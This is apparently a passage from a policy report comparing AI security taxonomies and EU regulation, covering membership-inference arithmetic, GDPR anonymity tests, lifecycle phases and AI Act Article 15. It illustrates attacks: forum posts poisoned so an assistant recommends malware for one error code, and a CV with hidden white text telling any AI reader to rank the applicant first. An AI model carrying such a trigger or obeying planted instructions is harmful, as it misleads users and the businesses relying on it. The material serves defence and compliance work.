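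| NIST | Privacy | Reconstruction, membership inference | Model extraction, prompt extraction, often property inference |
| MITRE ATLAS | Exfiltration | Membership inference | Extraction of the model |
| OWASP LLM list | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of personal data | Leaks of confidential business data |
| ENISA (2021) | Model or data disclosure | Leaks of personal data | Leaks of the model's details |
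| BSI | Privacy attacks | Reconstruction of training data, leaks of users' chats | Model theft, leaks of hidden instructions |
| ANSSI | Exfiltration | Theft of training data or user data | Theft of the model's parameters |

None of the categories concerns only one party, and property inference is the hardest to classify. If an attacker learns that 30% of the customers in a bank's training data had missed a payment, no individual customer's record has leaked, but the bank has lost a business secret.

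Preventing theft of the hospital's model can protect patients as well as the hospital, because someone with a stolen copy can query it for patients' data without limits or logs.

The two interests can also conflict. The owner is normally the victim in a security taxonomy, but data protection law also has to protect people from the owner. If the hospital's staff can use the model to learn something about a patient that they have no right to know, the patient's privacy is harmed even though nothing was stolen.

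### Membership inference in numbers

Membership inference works because models often perform better on examples from their training data. CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) describes a neural network that recognises household appliances from electricity use. If only a few households in the training data own a certain appliance, the network may be much more confident about them than about other owners. An attacker could use this difference to work out which households were in the training data.

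The clinic that fine-tuned a language model on patients' letters could measure this leak. In this invented example, a tester takes letters about 1,000 patients in the fine-tuning data (members) and 1,000 similar patients who are not in it (non-members). The tester scores how confidently the model predicts each letter, from 0 to 100, and guesses "member" whenever the score is above a cut-off.

| Cut-off | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct guesses overall |
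|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 600 | 200 | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| 99 | 50 | 1 | 5% | 0.1% | 52% |

The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker flags as members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker flags as members. If the model leaked nothing, the two rates would be equal at every cut-off.

The attack with the higher cut-off flags 51 people, and 50 of them are patients whose letters the clinic used. Its average accuracy across everyone doesn't show how exposed these 50 are, because that average looks weak next to the 50% that random guessing would achieve.

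Real attackers rarely face equal groups. Suppose the attacker has letters about 101,000 people, of whom 1,000 are members. With a cut-off of 80, he flags 600 members and 20,000 others, so only about 3% of his accusations are correct. With a cut-off of 99, he flags 50 members and 100 others, and a third are correct. The calculation is:

odds after the attack = odds before the attack × (true positive rate ÷ false positive rate)

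The odds of membership before the attack are 1 to 100. The true positive rate is 3 times the false positive rate at the lower cut-off and 50 times at the higher one, so after an accusation the odds become 3 to 100 and 1 to 2, respectively. This ratio measures how much an accusation raises the odds of membership, while the true positive rate is the share of members the attack identifies. A real test would need many more non-members, because one false positive in 1,000 is too few for a reliable estimate.

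### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

European regulators have made attacks like this part of a legal test. In September 2024, the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. National authorities had no common position. The answer matters because the GDPR does not apply to an anonymous model, so people cannot demand that its owner correct or delete what it contains about them.

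The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. Information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model designed to reveal personal data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous.

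Any other model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant:

1. that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
2. that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not

Both conditions have to hold "for any data subject", meaning every person in the data. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, so the developer counts as a possible adversary. They judge this likelihood by the cost and time required and the technology and other information available.

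The EDPB suggests testing against attribute inference (guessing a missing fact about a person), membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. Its list omits model extraction, which is in NIST's privacy class. The omission is consistent with the purpose of the GDPR, although the board wants authorities to consider the unintended disclosure of a model. Some of the vocabulary comes from American publishers. The Irish request cites OWASP for membership inference, and the EDPB cites the 2023 edition of the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues when discussing data extraction.

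The board gives no figure for "insignificant". The clinic could not rely on the 52% average, because the test applies to each person and the attack exposes 50 patients with near certainty when the groups are equal. It could argue that the attack requires the text of a patient's letter, which an outsider is unlikely to have. That argument would be weaker if the attacker were a former employee who had kept copies.

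The EDPB says that passing tests against known attacks proves resistance only to those attacks. It accepts that a public model may need more testing than one that only employees can use. If a developer's documents do not let a data protection authority confirm that the anonymisation was effective, the authority can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted personal data from the model.

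If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it truly anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier violation should not affect the model's later operation. If personal data remains and another company deploys the model, that company should first have checked that the developer did not train it unlawfully. Buyers' supply-chain checks therefore have to cover where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found an infringement.

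### CNIL's method

CNIL turned the opinion into a procedure for developers. CNIL (2025) stressed when it announced its recommendations in July that the GDPR often applies to models because they memorise training data. Developers first look for warning signs, such as names or exact birth dates, rare or duplicated records, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and training on personal data during fine-tuning. The absence of these signs does not prove that the model is safe, and in most cases CNIL expects the developer to test the model with attacks as well.

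It recommends starting with easy attacks. In one example, a hospital pre-trains a language model on public data and fine-tunes it on medical reports, after replacing the patients' identities with pseudonyms. Simple queries recover personal data from the public part. The hospital can stop there and assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract, or it can try more difficult attacks to find out whether they are better protected. Stopping takes less work, but the hospital then has to apply stricter safeguards.

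CNIL also accepts that using a system built on a non-anonymous model may fall outside the GDPR if users cannot reach the model itself, and filters and access limits make extraction through the system sufficiently unlikely. The provider must always test this by attacking the system. A company that downloads the same model and runs it without those protections could not claim that its use falls outside the GDPR.

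A developer's analysis of a model may be correct at first but become wrong as attacks improve. If someone extracts personal data from the model, the provider may have to notify CNIL within 72 hours. The provider is not necessarily at fault if it analysed the model properly and could not have foreseen the new technique. In serious cases, CNIL may require the provider to retrain or remove the model.

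Simulated attacks may also help people who want to exercise their rights by helping to establish whether a model has learned information about them, according to *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, a commentary on the guidance. But the false positive rate matters here too, so an attack good enough to warn a developer may still be weak evidence for an individual complaint. The research the EDPB cites includes *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, by Zhang and colleagues.

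### Few decisions so far

No court or authority appears to have published a decision applying the anonymity test to a particular model. Courts have used another part of the opinion, on "legitimate interest", a legal basis for using personal data without consent.

In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne allowed Meta to train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram, despite a challenge by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The court cited the EDPB's opinion when it accepted legitimate interest as a possible legal basis, according to BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the court also considered the risk of leaks, and thought that reproduction by the AI would be less serious because the posts were already public. A security taxonomy, by contrast, treats extracting a public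 post and extracting a medical letter as the same attack.

The Cologne hearing may also have settled a disagreement among German authorities. Hamburg's data protection authority had disagreed with the EDPB about personal data in language models. FAU (2025), a paper from a German university, reports that the authority explicitly gave up its position at the hearing, according to two independent sources.

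The best-known fine was the €15 million that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in November 2024, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. The fine predated the EDPB's opinion, so the authority could not have relied on it. The Court of Rome annulled the order in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court decided the case on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations. According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the order had been the only final GDPR enforcement decision about the launch of generative AI to the public.

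Informal pressure has achieved more. After the Irish regulator intervened, Meta paused its training plans for almost a year, then resumed them with better notices, an easier way to object and output filters. The Cross-Border Data Forum considers such changes important but points out that they don't create precedents. Developers still have no case that shows how much leakage the law tolerates.

Draft EDPB guidelines of July 2026 may also change the definition behind the test. They would treat data as anonymous if nobody can isolate a person's record, link it to another record or draw a "specific and meaningful inference" from it, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026). Data that fails one of these criteria would need further assessment. It's unclear whether a one-in-three chance that a patient's letter was in the training data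 would count as such an inference. Mondaq's *Think your data is anonymous?* (2026) explains that under the same draft, data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another.

The European Commission has proposed writing a version of this relative approach into the GDPR. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that the proposal would narrow the law too much, according to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026).

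### ANSSI's need-to-know rules

ANSSI deals with the same leaks as a matter of access control. Its starting point is technical. A document store can check who is asking before it returns a file, but a neural network has no such check for what it learned in training. Three recommendations follow from this:

- R7 is to map the datasets used in training, deployment and production, including users' queries and the model's answers.
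- R8 is to decide at the design stage which data goes into training and which stays in a store with access rights, and when to retrain the model and on what data.
- R18 is to train a model only on data that its users are entitled to see.

Suppose a company wants an assistant that can answer questions about salaries. If it trains the model on the salary list, any employee with access to the assistant might be able to extract a colleague's pay. If it leaves the list in a document store, the assistant can retrieve an entry only for users with permission to see it. But if the company later trains the model on conversations in which HR staff discussed salaries, the figures end up in the model anyway.

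These rules follow the need-to-know principle, which applies to any confidential information, so R18 covers even a secret engine design that contains no personal data. R18 would also allow some uses that the GDPR might forbid. For example, it would let an HR department train a model on employees' sick notes to predict who will resign, as long as every user of the model is entitled to read the notes. This could conflict with the GDPR, because health data has special protection and the employees handed in the notes for another purpose.

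ANSSI's rules are still a useful part of compliance for a company that processes personal data. The map that R7 requires shows where personal data enters the system, and R18 reduces the harm from a successful extraction attack. The company also needs CNIL's guidance for issues that access control does not cover.

### NIST's privacy work

NIST has treated privacy as a separate subject for years, so a comparison based only on its attack taxonomy would understate the American side. Its Privacy Framework, published in January 2020, is a voluntary tool for managing the risks that data processing creates for individuals. It covers harm from processing that works as intended, with no attacker or breach. European data protection authorities have a similar concern, but unlike NIST they can investigate and issue fines. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 also includes privacy among the characteristics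 of trustworthy AI.

In March 2025, NIST published guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, a technique that both the EDPB and CNIL recommend considering. A developer adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the model. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the limit. In the basic version, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.72. This puts a ceiling on every membership inference attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet:

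true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate

With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker could expect to find at most about 0.27% of members. In the clinic example, that would be two or three patients instead of 50. The clinic's ratio of 50 would be possible only if ε were at least 3.9. Differential privacy usually makes the model less accurate, especially with little training data.

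A developer also has to decide what counts as one record. If a patient has ten letters and the developer sets ε = 1 for each letter, the guarantee for the patient weakens to ε = 10. The factor e^ε is then about 22,000, which gives no protection in practice. Because the EDPB's test concerns every person in the data, a European clinic would have to set the limit per patient.

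## How do they use the lifecycle of an AI system?

The lifecycle of an AI system runs from design through data collection, training and operation to retirement. A scheme based on the lifecycle groups threats by the phase in which they arise. This is convenient for organisations because different people usually work on each phase. For example, engineers who collect training data need to know about poisoning, while staff who run a finished chatbot need to know about prompt injection.

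Lifecycle phases are more useful for planning than NIST's attacker goals or ATLAS's tactics, because a project manager can use them to see which protections the team needs now and which can wait.

Classifying attacks by phase also has a weakness, because some attacks fit more than one phase. *Analyse des attaques sur les systèmes de l'IA* (2026), a white paper by a French working group from Campus Cyber and Hub France IA, gives the example of a chatbot that looks up answers in company documents. The company converts the documents into embeddings in the training phase and the chatbot consults them in operation, so an attacker could tamper with them at either point.

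### The phases in each scheme

ENISA has the longest list of the public agencies, with 12 phases. The first is the business goal, followed by four phases for data and four for choosing, training, tuning and adapting a model. The last three are deployment, maintenance and "business understanding", which means checking whether the model was worth building. ENISA used the phases to find the assets that need protection, and then mapped its 74 threats to them. It calls the lifecycle generic and says that real projects may skip phases.

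ANSSI divides the lifecycle into training, deployment and production phases. Its recommendation R1 is to identify and apply security measures in each phase, taking into account which tasks the organisation has outsourced. Each phase corresponds to a set of computers and the people with access to them. For example, a company might train a model in a public cloud and run it on its own servers.

BSI numbers its risks in lifecycle order within each category, and readers can infer the phase from each risk's description. For example, R17 (poisoned training data) belongs to data collection and R18 (poisoned reference documents) belongs to operation.

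NIST's taxonomy has two stages of learning, training and deployment. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single training stage hides important differences. It proposes 32 stages, starting a new one wherever the possible attackers, the exposed material or the means of access change. For instance, it separates ordinary fine-tuning from alignment, the training that uses human preferences to shape a model's behaviour. The people who write example answers could poison fine-tuning, and the people who rank answers could poison alignment, so a company would have to check different staff and data for each.

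The objection is fair for NIST's formal categories, although the taxonomy's text does distinguish pre-training from fine-tuning. Batzolis and colleagues derived their 32 proposed stages from the literature, and they acknowledge that so many are demanding to use. Nobody has yet tested the stages on a large set of attacks.

The most complete set of phases in an official European document comes from ETSI, a standards body based in France. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has the number EN 304 223. The current version, 2.1.1, dates from December 2025 and follows a technical specification of April 2025. It is a European Standard, which does not by itself make it a harmonised standard. It has 13 principles in five phases:

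- *Secure design* has four principles, including staff training and an analysis of threats.
- *Secure development* has five, which cover assets, infrastructure, suppliers, documentation and testing.
- *Secure deployment* has one, on informing and supporting users.
- *Secure maintenance* has two, on updates and monitoring.
- *Secure end of life* has one, on the disposal of data and models.

For most principles, ETSI also names who is primarily responsible, such as developers, system operators or data custodians. This helps when several companies are involved in a system's lifecycle.

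The table compares the schemes using the seven AI lifecycle phases defined by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. BSI's column covers only its 12 numbered attacks, placed in phases according to their descriptions.

| OECD phase | ENISA (2020) | ANSSI | BSI's attacks | NIST's taxonomy | ETSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Business goal definition | Training | None | None | Design |
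| Collecting and processing data | Ingestion, exploration, pre-processing, feature selection | Training | R17 | Training | Development |
| Building or adapting a model | Model selection, training, tuning, transfer learning | Training | R19, R20 | Training | Development |
| Testing | Part of training and tuning | Training and deployment | None | None | Development |
| Deployment | Model deployment, business understanding | Deployment | None | Deployment | Deployment |
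| Operation and maintenance | Model maintenance | Production | R18, R21 to R28 | Deployment | Maintenance |
| Retirement | None | None | None | None | End of life |

ANSSI and NIST use "deployment" differently. For ANSSI, it is the step between training and use, when a company installs and checks the system. For NIST, it includes the whole time the model is in use, so a French reader would usually call a "deployment-time attack" in an American report an attack in production.

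### Are three phases enough?

Campus Cyber and Hub France IA compared the lifecycles of the OECD, ISO (the international standards organisation), ANSSI and ENISA because they needed one as the first level of their own attack taxonomy. They found ANSSI's three phases relevant but too coarse for a detailed classification. They place the first four of the OECD's seven phases (planning, data collection, model building and testing) within ANSSI's training phase, so a poisoned dataset and a tampered test would get the same label.

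They adopted the OECD's lifecycle because it was detailed enough and easy to align with the others. ISO's has more detail on verification and validation than they needed. They considered ENISA's closer to the OECD's but found that it had little on maintenance, and they noted that neither ENISA nor ANSSI has a phase for retirement.

The place of testing in ANSSI's lifecycle is open to question. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA put it in the training phase, but ANSSI puts its recommendations on security audits (R23) and tests of answers (R24) under deployment. The table therefore lists both phases.

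The criticism of ANSSI's phases is right for sorting attacks, but that was not their main purpose. A company can reasonably maintain three separate technical environments, but seven would be expensive and add little protection. ANSSI also says its lifecycle is only an example to make the recommendations easier to understand.

The white paper's seven OECD phases separate attacks that occur during development much better than ANSSI's three, but most of its material on individual attacks still falls in one phase. Of about 43 pages of practical sheets on these attacks, about 28 concern operation and maintenance, and almost none concern planning or testing.

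The missing retirement phase is a more serious gap. Batzolis and colleagues describe three dangers after a company stops using a model: someone may extract data from the old parameters, access keys may still work, and an attacker may register the retired model's name and publish a malicious model under it. ANSSI's closest advice is to make sure subcontractors securely delete training data before reusing their computers.

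Batzolis and colleagues say that ENISA covers the lifecycle up to decommissioning, which contradicts the French finding. They may have had another ENISA publication in mind. However, the 2020 report could lead to either reading, because its introduction to the lifecycle mentions disposal but its 12 phases do not include it.

### Poisoned data that survives retraining

Suppose a software company trains a support assistant on posts from public forums. Before the company collects the posts, an attacker adds several hundred that recommend a "repair tool" from his own website for error 7041. The assistant learns this recommendation but answers all other questions normally. After release, a customer asks about error 7041, follows the assistant's advice and installs malware. The company retrains the model a month later, but the assistant still recommends the tool.

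The poison can survive retraining in three ways. ANSSI notes that retraining usually repeats only fine-tuning or alignment, so the new version may inherit parameters from the original, poisoned training. A complete retraining would also fail to remove it if the company reused the same posts. The third way is a feedback loop, in which conversations from the running system, including the assistant's own bad advice, become training data. Further training on clean data might weaken the association, but the company could not rely on this.

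| Point in the attack | By goal (NIST) | By progress (ATLAS) | By lifecycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company collects the posts | Integrity violation by poisoning, for which the attacker needs control of some training data | Preparation, outside the company's systems | Data collection: check the sources and record them |
| A customer gets the bad advice | The same integrity violation, now visible | Impact | Operation: examine logs and test answers |
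| The company retrains the model | The same poisoning | Persistence, meaning that the attacker's influence continues | Back to collection: check the old and new data |

NIST's label stays the same at all three points, so it is good for reporting the incident but does not help the company decide when to act. An investigator who starts from the customer's complaint can use ATLAS to look for earlier steps, although the first one left no trace on the company's network. The lifecycle is the most useful of the three before any harm occurs, because the data team can see from it that the problem could start with them.

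ANSSI's recommendations protect the company at only some of these points. R19 is to protect the integrity of training data, for example by checking a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would reveal whether an intruder had edited the dataset after collection. But these posts were poisoned before the company collected them, so the bad data would pass every later check. R20 applies similar checks to the trained model's files and has the same limitation.

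In R12, ANSSI recommends isolating training, deployment and production, with separate networks, servers, storage and accounts for each. A criminal who steals a password for the live chatbot should not be able to use it to reach the training data. ANSSI thinks this isolation is particularly important because different people usually have access to each environment. But in the forum case, the company itself brought the poison into the training environment, so R12 would not have stopped it.

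In recommendation R21, ANSSI advises against retraining a model directly in production. Retraining should restart the three-phase cycle, with each phase in its own environment. ANSSI also advises using datasets that people have selected and tested, and avoiding "online learning", in which a model keeps learning from the inputs it receives. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA demonstrate their attack sheets with a well-known example of this danger, Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day of its release in 2016 after users got it to post abuse.

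R21 gives the support company a chance to catch the poisoned data, because somebody has to approve a dataset before the new version goes live. But if nobody tests the new version on error 7041, the bad advice will pass through all three phases again. R21 also slows updates, which is a problem for a fraud detector that has to keep up with new tricks.

ETSI deals more directly with poisoned data from outside. It warns that developers who use public data will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document where the data came from, and recommends recording at least the web address and the time of collection. These records do not prevent the attack, but once the customer complains, the company can search them for the attacker's posts, find every model trained on those posts, and remove the posts before retraining.

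Later in the example, ETSI also requires developers, custodians and operators to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback. It recommends treating a major update like a new model, with new security tests, and being able to restore a "known good state". In the forum case, last month's backup would be poisoned too, so the company would need the collection dates to find a version from before the poisoning.

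If the company abandoned the assistant in the end-of-life phase and passed the forum dataset to a subsidiary, the poisoned data would go with it. ETSI's rules on transferring and disposing of data are meant to stop security problems from spreading between systems in this way.

ENISA's 12 phases would help the company trace the problem to a specific phase, "data ingestion". However, a footnote in ENISA's lifecycle chapter states that the report assumes the data sources are protected and secure. The report does list threats to data elsewhere, including manipulated labels, but a reader who relied only on the lifecycle would assume the sources were secure even though the attacker had compromised them.

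### Is lifecycle thinking European?

The European documents use lifecycle phases more than the American attack catalogues do. ENISA maps threats to phases, ANSSI groups many of its recommendations by phase, and ETSI organises its whole standard around them. None of the three American catalogues is organised mainly by phase.

Other American documents show that this is not a difference in national thinking. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 describes an AI system in six stages, from planning and design to operation and monitoring, which correspond closely to the first six of the OECD's seven. It covers decommissioning separately, as part of an organisation's general governance. Batzolis and colleagues point out that NIST organises the framework's requirements by function (govern, map, measure and manage) and does not assign them to stages. A company that uses the framework therefore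 has to work out for itself which requirements apply at each stage.

In November 2023, the British NCSC and the American CISA issued guidelines for secure AI development, divided into design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. ANSSI co-signed them five months before it published its own guide. In May 2025, the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued joint guidance on AI data security with British, Australian and New Zealand agencies. It assigns data risks to the six stages of NIST's framework, and poisoned data is one of its three main concerns. A defender could apply this guidance to the forum case almost as easily as they could apply ETSI's standard.

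*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scores frameworks on how well they cover 193 security items in the design, development and operation of multi-agent systems. Generative AI guidance from the CDAO, the US defence department's digital and AI office, had the highest average score for development (1.93), which the paper attributes to requirements on detecting poisoned data, listing software components and testing security. The guidance also scored highest for operation (1.65), just ahead of OWASP's agentic list (1.64), which scored highest for design (2.05). The scores cover only multi-agent systems, so they don't show how well the same documents would handle an ordinary classifier.

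The European texts also have mixed origins. ENISA based its lifecycle on work by several European bodies, including BSI, and by NIST, Microsoft and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, an American research group. According to Wired-Gov, a British public sector news site, ETSI's standard builds on the NCSC and CISA guidelines and on the UK government's code of practice for AI security. The standard's definition of end users still refers to "the voluntary Code". Of its 25 references, 12 are to publications by American organisations such as NIST, MITRE, OWASP, Google and OpenAI, while one is to an ENISA publication and one to a BSI publication.

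Even the French working group that looked for the best lifecycle chose the one from the OECD, whose members include the United States as well as most EU countries. But ENISA published a detailed mapping of threats to phases in 2020, more than two years before NIST's framework, so Europeans were early users of the approach. The clearest French contribution is a narrower one by ANSSI, which turned the phases into rules an auditor can check, covering separate computers, separate accounts and where retraining may take place.

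## What role do certification and law play?

A list of attacks becomes a requirement when a law, standard or contract obliges someone to show that they have dealt with each entry. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does this by naming five threats that makers of high-risk AI systems must address.

A hypothetical company sells software that ranks job applications, and the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. An applicant adds a sentence to his CV in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads it to rank him first.

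### The attack list in Article 15

Article 15(5) requires a high-risk system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must choose measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, these measures must prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the five threats in the table.

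| Article 15 | Closest NIST term | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: manipulating the training dataset | Data poisoning, including targeted and backdoor poisoning | Close |
| Model poisoning: manipulating pre-trained components used in training | Model poisoning under the supply chain heading (.051) | Close, but NIST also counts harmful updates in federated learning |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion: inputs designed to make the model err | Evasion (.022) | Close for predictive AI |
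| Confidentiality attacks | Privacy (.03) | Close, including theft of the model |
| Model flaws | None | A weakness, not an attack |

Article 15 doesn't name availability attacks, misuse or prompt injection. The applicant's hidden sentence could count as "model evasion" in BSI's broad sense, but not in NIST's. The company has to deal with the trick either way, because the applicant is an outsider trying to change the system's output, and the word "include" means that the five threats are not a complete list.

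The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is harder to apply to insiders. An employee with legitimate access who corrupts the training data is not obviously a third party, although measures against data poisoning would help no matter who corrupted it. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers a recruiter who jailbreaks software she has paid for.

On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft successor to the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. The draft's keywords still include data poisoning and evasion, so its broad categories will probably still match Article 15. But the document's number has changed from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102, and anyone who cites NIST's identifiers in a contract should check them again when the final version appears.

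### Which systems the article covers

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover some of the best-known attacks. The office assistant that leaked files after reading a hidden instruction would normally not be high-risk, because summarising documents is not on the Act's list. The road-sign sticker attack is also largely outside Article 15, because the AI Act leaves the cybersecurity of cars to the EU's separate vehicle approval rules. The clinic's language model would be high-risk if the clinic used it as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

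The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, such as the one behind a chatbot. Providers of the most advanced models must protect them adequately against cyberattacks, but the Act gives no list of attacks for these models comparable to Article 15's. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a note last updated in October 2026, the European Commission had not yet requested standards for these models. It points providers to a voluntary code of practice instead.

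The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that legislators set fixed dates instead of linking them to the standards, so companies should not count on another delay.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
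| April and August 2025 | The standards bodies miss the first deadline, then the extended one |
| 7 May 2026 | The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, goes out for comment |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard under the AI Act appears, on quality management |
| 12 January 2027 | Planned publication of the cybersecurity standard |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit checks and biometrics |
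| 2 August 2028 | Rules apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

The recruitment company therefore has 16 more months than under the 2024 text. If its software is on the market before December 2027, the Act will apply only once the company changes the design significantly.

### From the law to a standard

Article 15 doesn't specify how much protection is enough. The EU usually leaves this to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. When the Commission cites one of their standards in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a provider who follows it is presumed to conform. An authority that doubts the provider's compliance then has to show what is wrong. A provider can instead justify its own approach.

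A standard's publication and its citation in the Official Journal are separate steps. Luxembourg's standards office listed EN 18286, the quality management standard, as published in July, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), but the Commission cited it in the Official Journal only in October. The presumption of conformity covers Article 17 of the Act, on quality management (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026), so it doesn't help with Article 15.

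The cybersecurity standard was still in development in late October. Even if it is published in January as planned, it will not give providers a presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. CEN and CENELEC sent it out for comment more than eight months after the planned date, and the German consultation, run by DIN, ended on 15 July.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they call an exceptional and temporary fast track for AI standards. If the national members approve a draft at the comment stage, the organisations can skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If they use this route for prEN 18282, the first edition could contain weaknesses that reviewers had already pointed out.

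Outsiders also have trouble following the process. In November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public should have access to certain harmonised standards on toy safety because they form part of EU law, but a draft is not yet part of EU law.

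### What prEN 18282 asks a provider to show

The draft's full title is *Artificial intelligence - Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). It covers only what is specific to AI and leaves ordinary security, such as passwords and network protection, to other standards. A provider would have to work through the following steps and document the result of each:

1. Describe the relevant circumstances, including the purpose of the system, its operating conditions and the assets that need protection.
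2. Identify the system's AI-specific vulnerabilities.
3. Identify the threats that could exploit them.
4. Decide which risks matter and which to accept.
5. Choose measures against them.
6. Test the system.
7. Explain the remaining security matters in the instructions for use.

The draft's first four steps, from assets to threats and vulnerabilities, follow almost the same method as ENISA's 2020 threat landscape. The fifth turns Article 15's list into a grid of 25 cells, with separate measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five threats.

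For the recruitment company, one cell might cover how it would detect that someone had poisoned its training data, and another how it would limit the damage from a poisoned model it had already installed. This requires more of the company than stating that it "has addressed poisoning", because it has to consider what happens after prevention fails.

The tests cover resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, leaks of confidential information and model exploitation, plus combined tests in which a red team plays the attacker. The provider also has to consider what the attacker knows and set acceptance criteria. Under the draft, certain lifecycle events trigger a test, so passing once before release would not be enough.

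Several definitions in the draft are wider than Article 15's wording:

- *Data poisoning* includes tampering with data that a system consults during operation. This covers BSI's R18 (knowledge poisoning), although the law mentions only the training dataset.
- *Model poisoning* includes tampering with parameters, architecture and the training process as well as with pre-trained components.
- *Confidentiality attacks* include the extraction of hidden instructions, as well as membership inference and model theft.
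- *Model deserialisation attacks* use code that runs when someone loads a model file, the problem behind ANSSI's advice against pickle files.

The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, so the company would find the applicant's trick by name. But its section on measures against threats to generative AI is about one page long, while the five threats in Article 15 get about 11 pages. The law's list clearly shaped where the drafters put their effort. A company that uses a language model to rank CVs will need more detailed guidance on prompt injection, and BSI's guide on evasion attacks is a better source for that.

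One of the document's principles is that it "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks". Another lets a provider use an alternative to a technique that is not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies this in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible in a field where many defences fail, but it means two companies could claim to follow the same standard after doing quite different things.

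### Who checks the provider

Most high-risk systems will not need a certificate from an outside body. Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, providers of systems for uses such as recruitment, education and credit assessment carry out the conformity assessment themselves. A provider of recruitment software, for example, would check its quality management, documentation and development process against the Act, sign a declaration, put the CE marking on the product and register it in an EU database. Authorities can inspect the system later, and breaches of the high-risk rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

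Biometric systems, such as face recognition, face stricter rules. The provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or a substitute adopted by the Commission. Otherwise it needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor authorised by a member state. A missing cybersecurity standard could therefore force some companies to pay for an outside assessment. For AI in products such as medical devices, the assessment is part of the existing procedure for the product.

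CEN and CENELEC are also preparing prEN 18285, a framework for conformity assessment, which Portail Qualité still listed as under development in July. The European Commission plans an EU capacity for evaluating AI models, which will mainly work on general-purpose models. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says in a footnote that this capacity "will not be a conformity assessment body", so the recruitment company could not ask it for a certificate.

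### The place of the ETSI standard

ETSI's EN 304 223 is a finished European Standard, while prEN 18282 is a draft. But following EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15 of the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the Act's standards and has not cited EN 304 223 under the Act.

The ETSI standard also differs in scope. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) reports that the standard covers systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI, and lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks. It applies whether or not a system is high-risk. The office assistant, which Article 15 does not cover, could therefore meet ETSI's requirements, and a customer could require this by contract.

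ETSI was also working on TS 104 216, a companion document for assessing conformity, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The British government wants companies to adopt EN 304 223 and planned to align its own code of practice with it. The standard may have more influence in Britain, where it has government backing and no AI Act to compete with, than in the EU.

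### How the Cyber Resilience Act connects

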